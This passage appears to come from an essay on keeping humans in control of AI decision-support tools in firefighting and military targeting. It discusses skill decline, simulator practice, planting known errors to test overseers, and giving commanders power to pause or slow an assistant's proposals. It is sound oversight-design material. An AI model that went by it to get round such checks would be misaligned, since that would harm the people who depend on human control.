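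Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and planting known errors to see who catches them. *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department* (Richio, 2024) reports similar themes from interviews with members of the department, including keeping decisions with people, fears of complacency and the need to maintain skills. FireRescue1's *From prompting to performance* (2026) proposes training standards that define what staff must know and do for each task involving AI.

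There is better evidence that skills decline than that any particular amount of practice prevents the decline, since neither study of skill tested a training schedule. Practice will also help only if it meets the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for intuition, especially quick and clear feedback. A commander who plans an evacuation on paper and never finds out how it would have ended learns little. A fire service could use the simulator runs that measure its commanders without the assistant as practice, since each run shows the commander the result. Planted errors also belong in the simulator, because at a real fire a false road report could reach the crews before anyone withdrew it.

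### Power to slow the tempo

A person can have the right to refuse each plan but be unable to keep up with the number of plans. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Final authority may therefore need to include the power to control the pace of strikes, such as by halving their rate or pausing a whole category of them, without having to prove that any single target is wrong.

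The best evidence for this is the Tornado shootdown. The board of inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, but this is one case, judged afterwards. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming for them, and if they had been right, the same delay could have killed them. Small Wars Journal objects more generally that "the enemy also gets a vote", since an army that slows down may lose to one that doesn't.

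That objection is weaker when the target can't move. Waiting a few hours to confirm what a building in Minab contained might have sacrificed some surprise, but the military would still have been free to strike everything it was sure of. A few hours' delay would probably have lost little with the Chinese ship either, because a cargo ship is slow and easy to follow. Designers can work out in advance how much time each type of action allows, so that the people in charge know which parts of an operation they can slow down and what they would lose by doing so.

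At the warehouse, the fire determines how quickly the commander must decide, and she can gain time only through measures such as the water curtain. She can, however, slow the assistant by saying "hold changes". It should then stop proposing new routes, keep the present plan on the screen, and interrupt her only when a deadline is about to pass or someone reports that the route is blocked.
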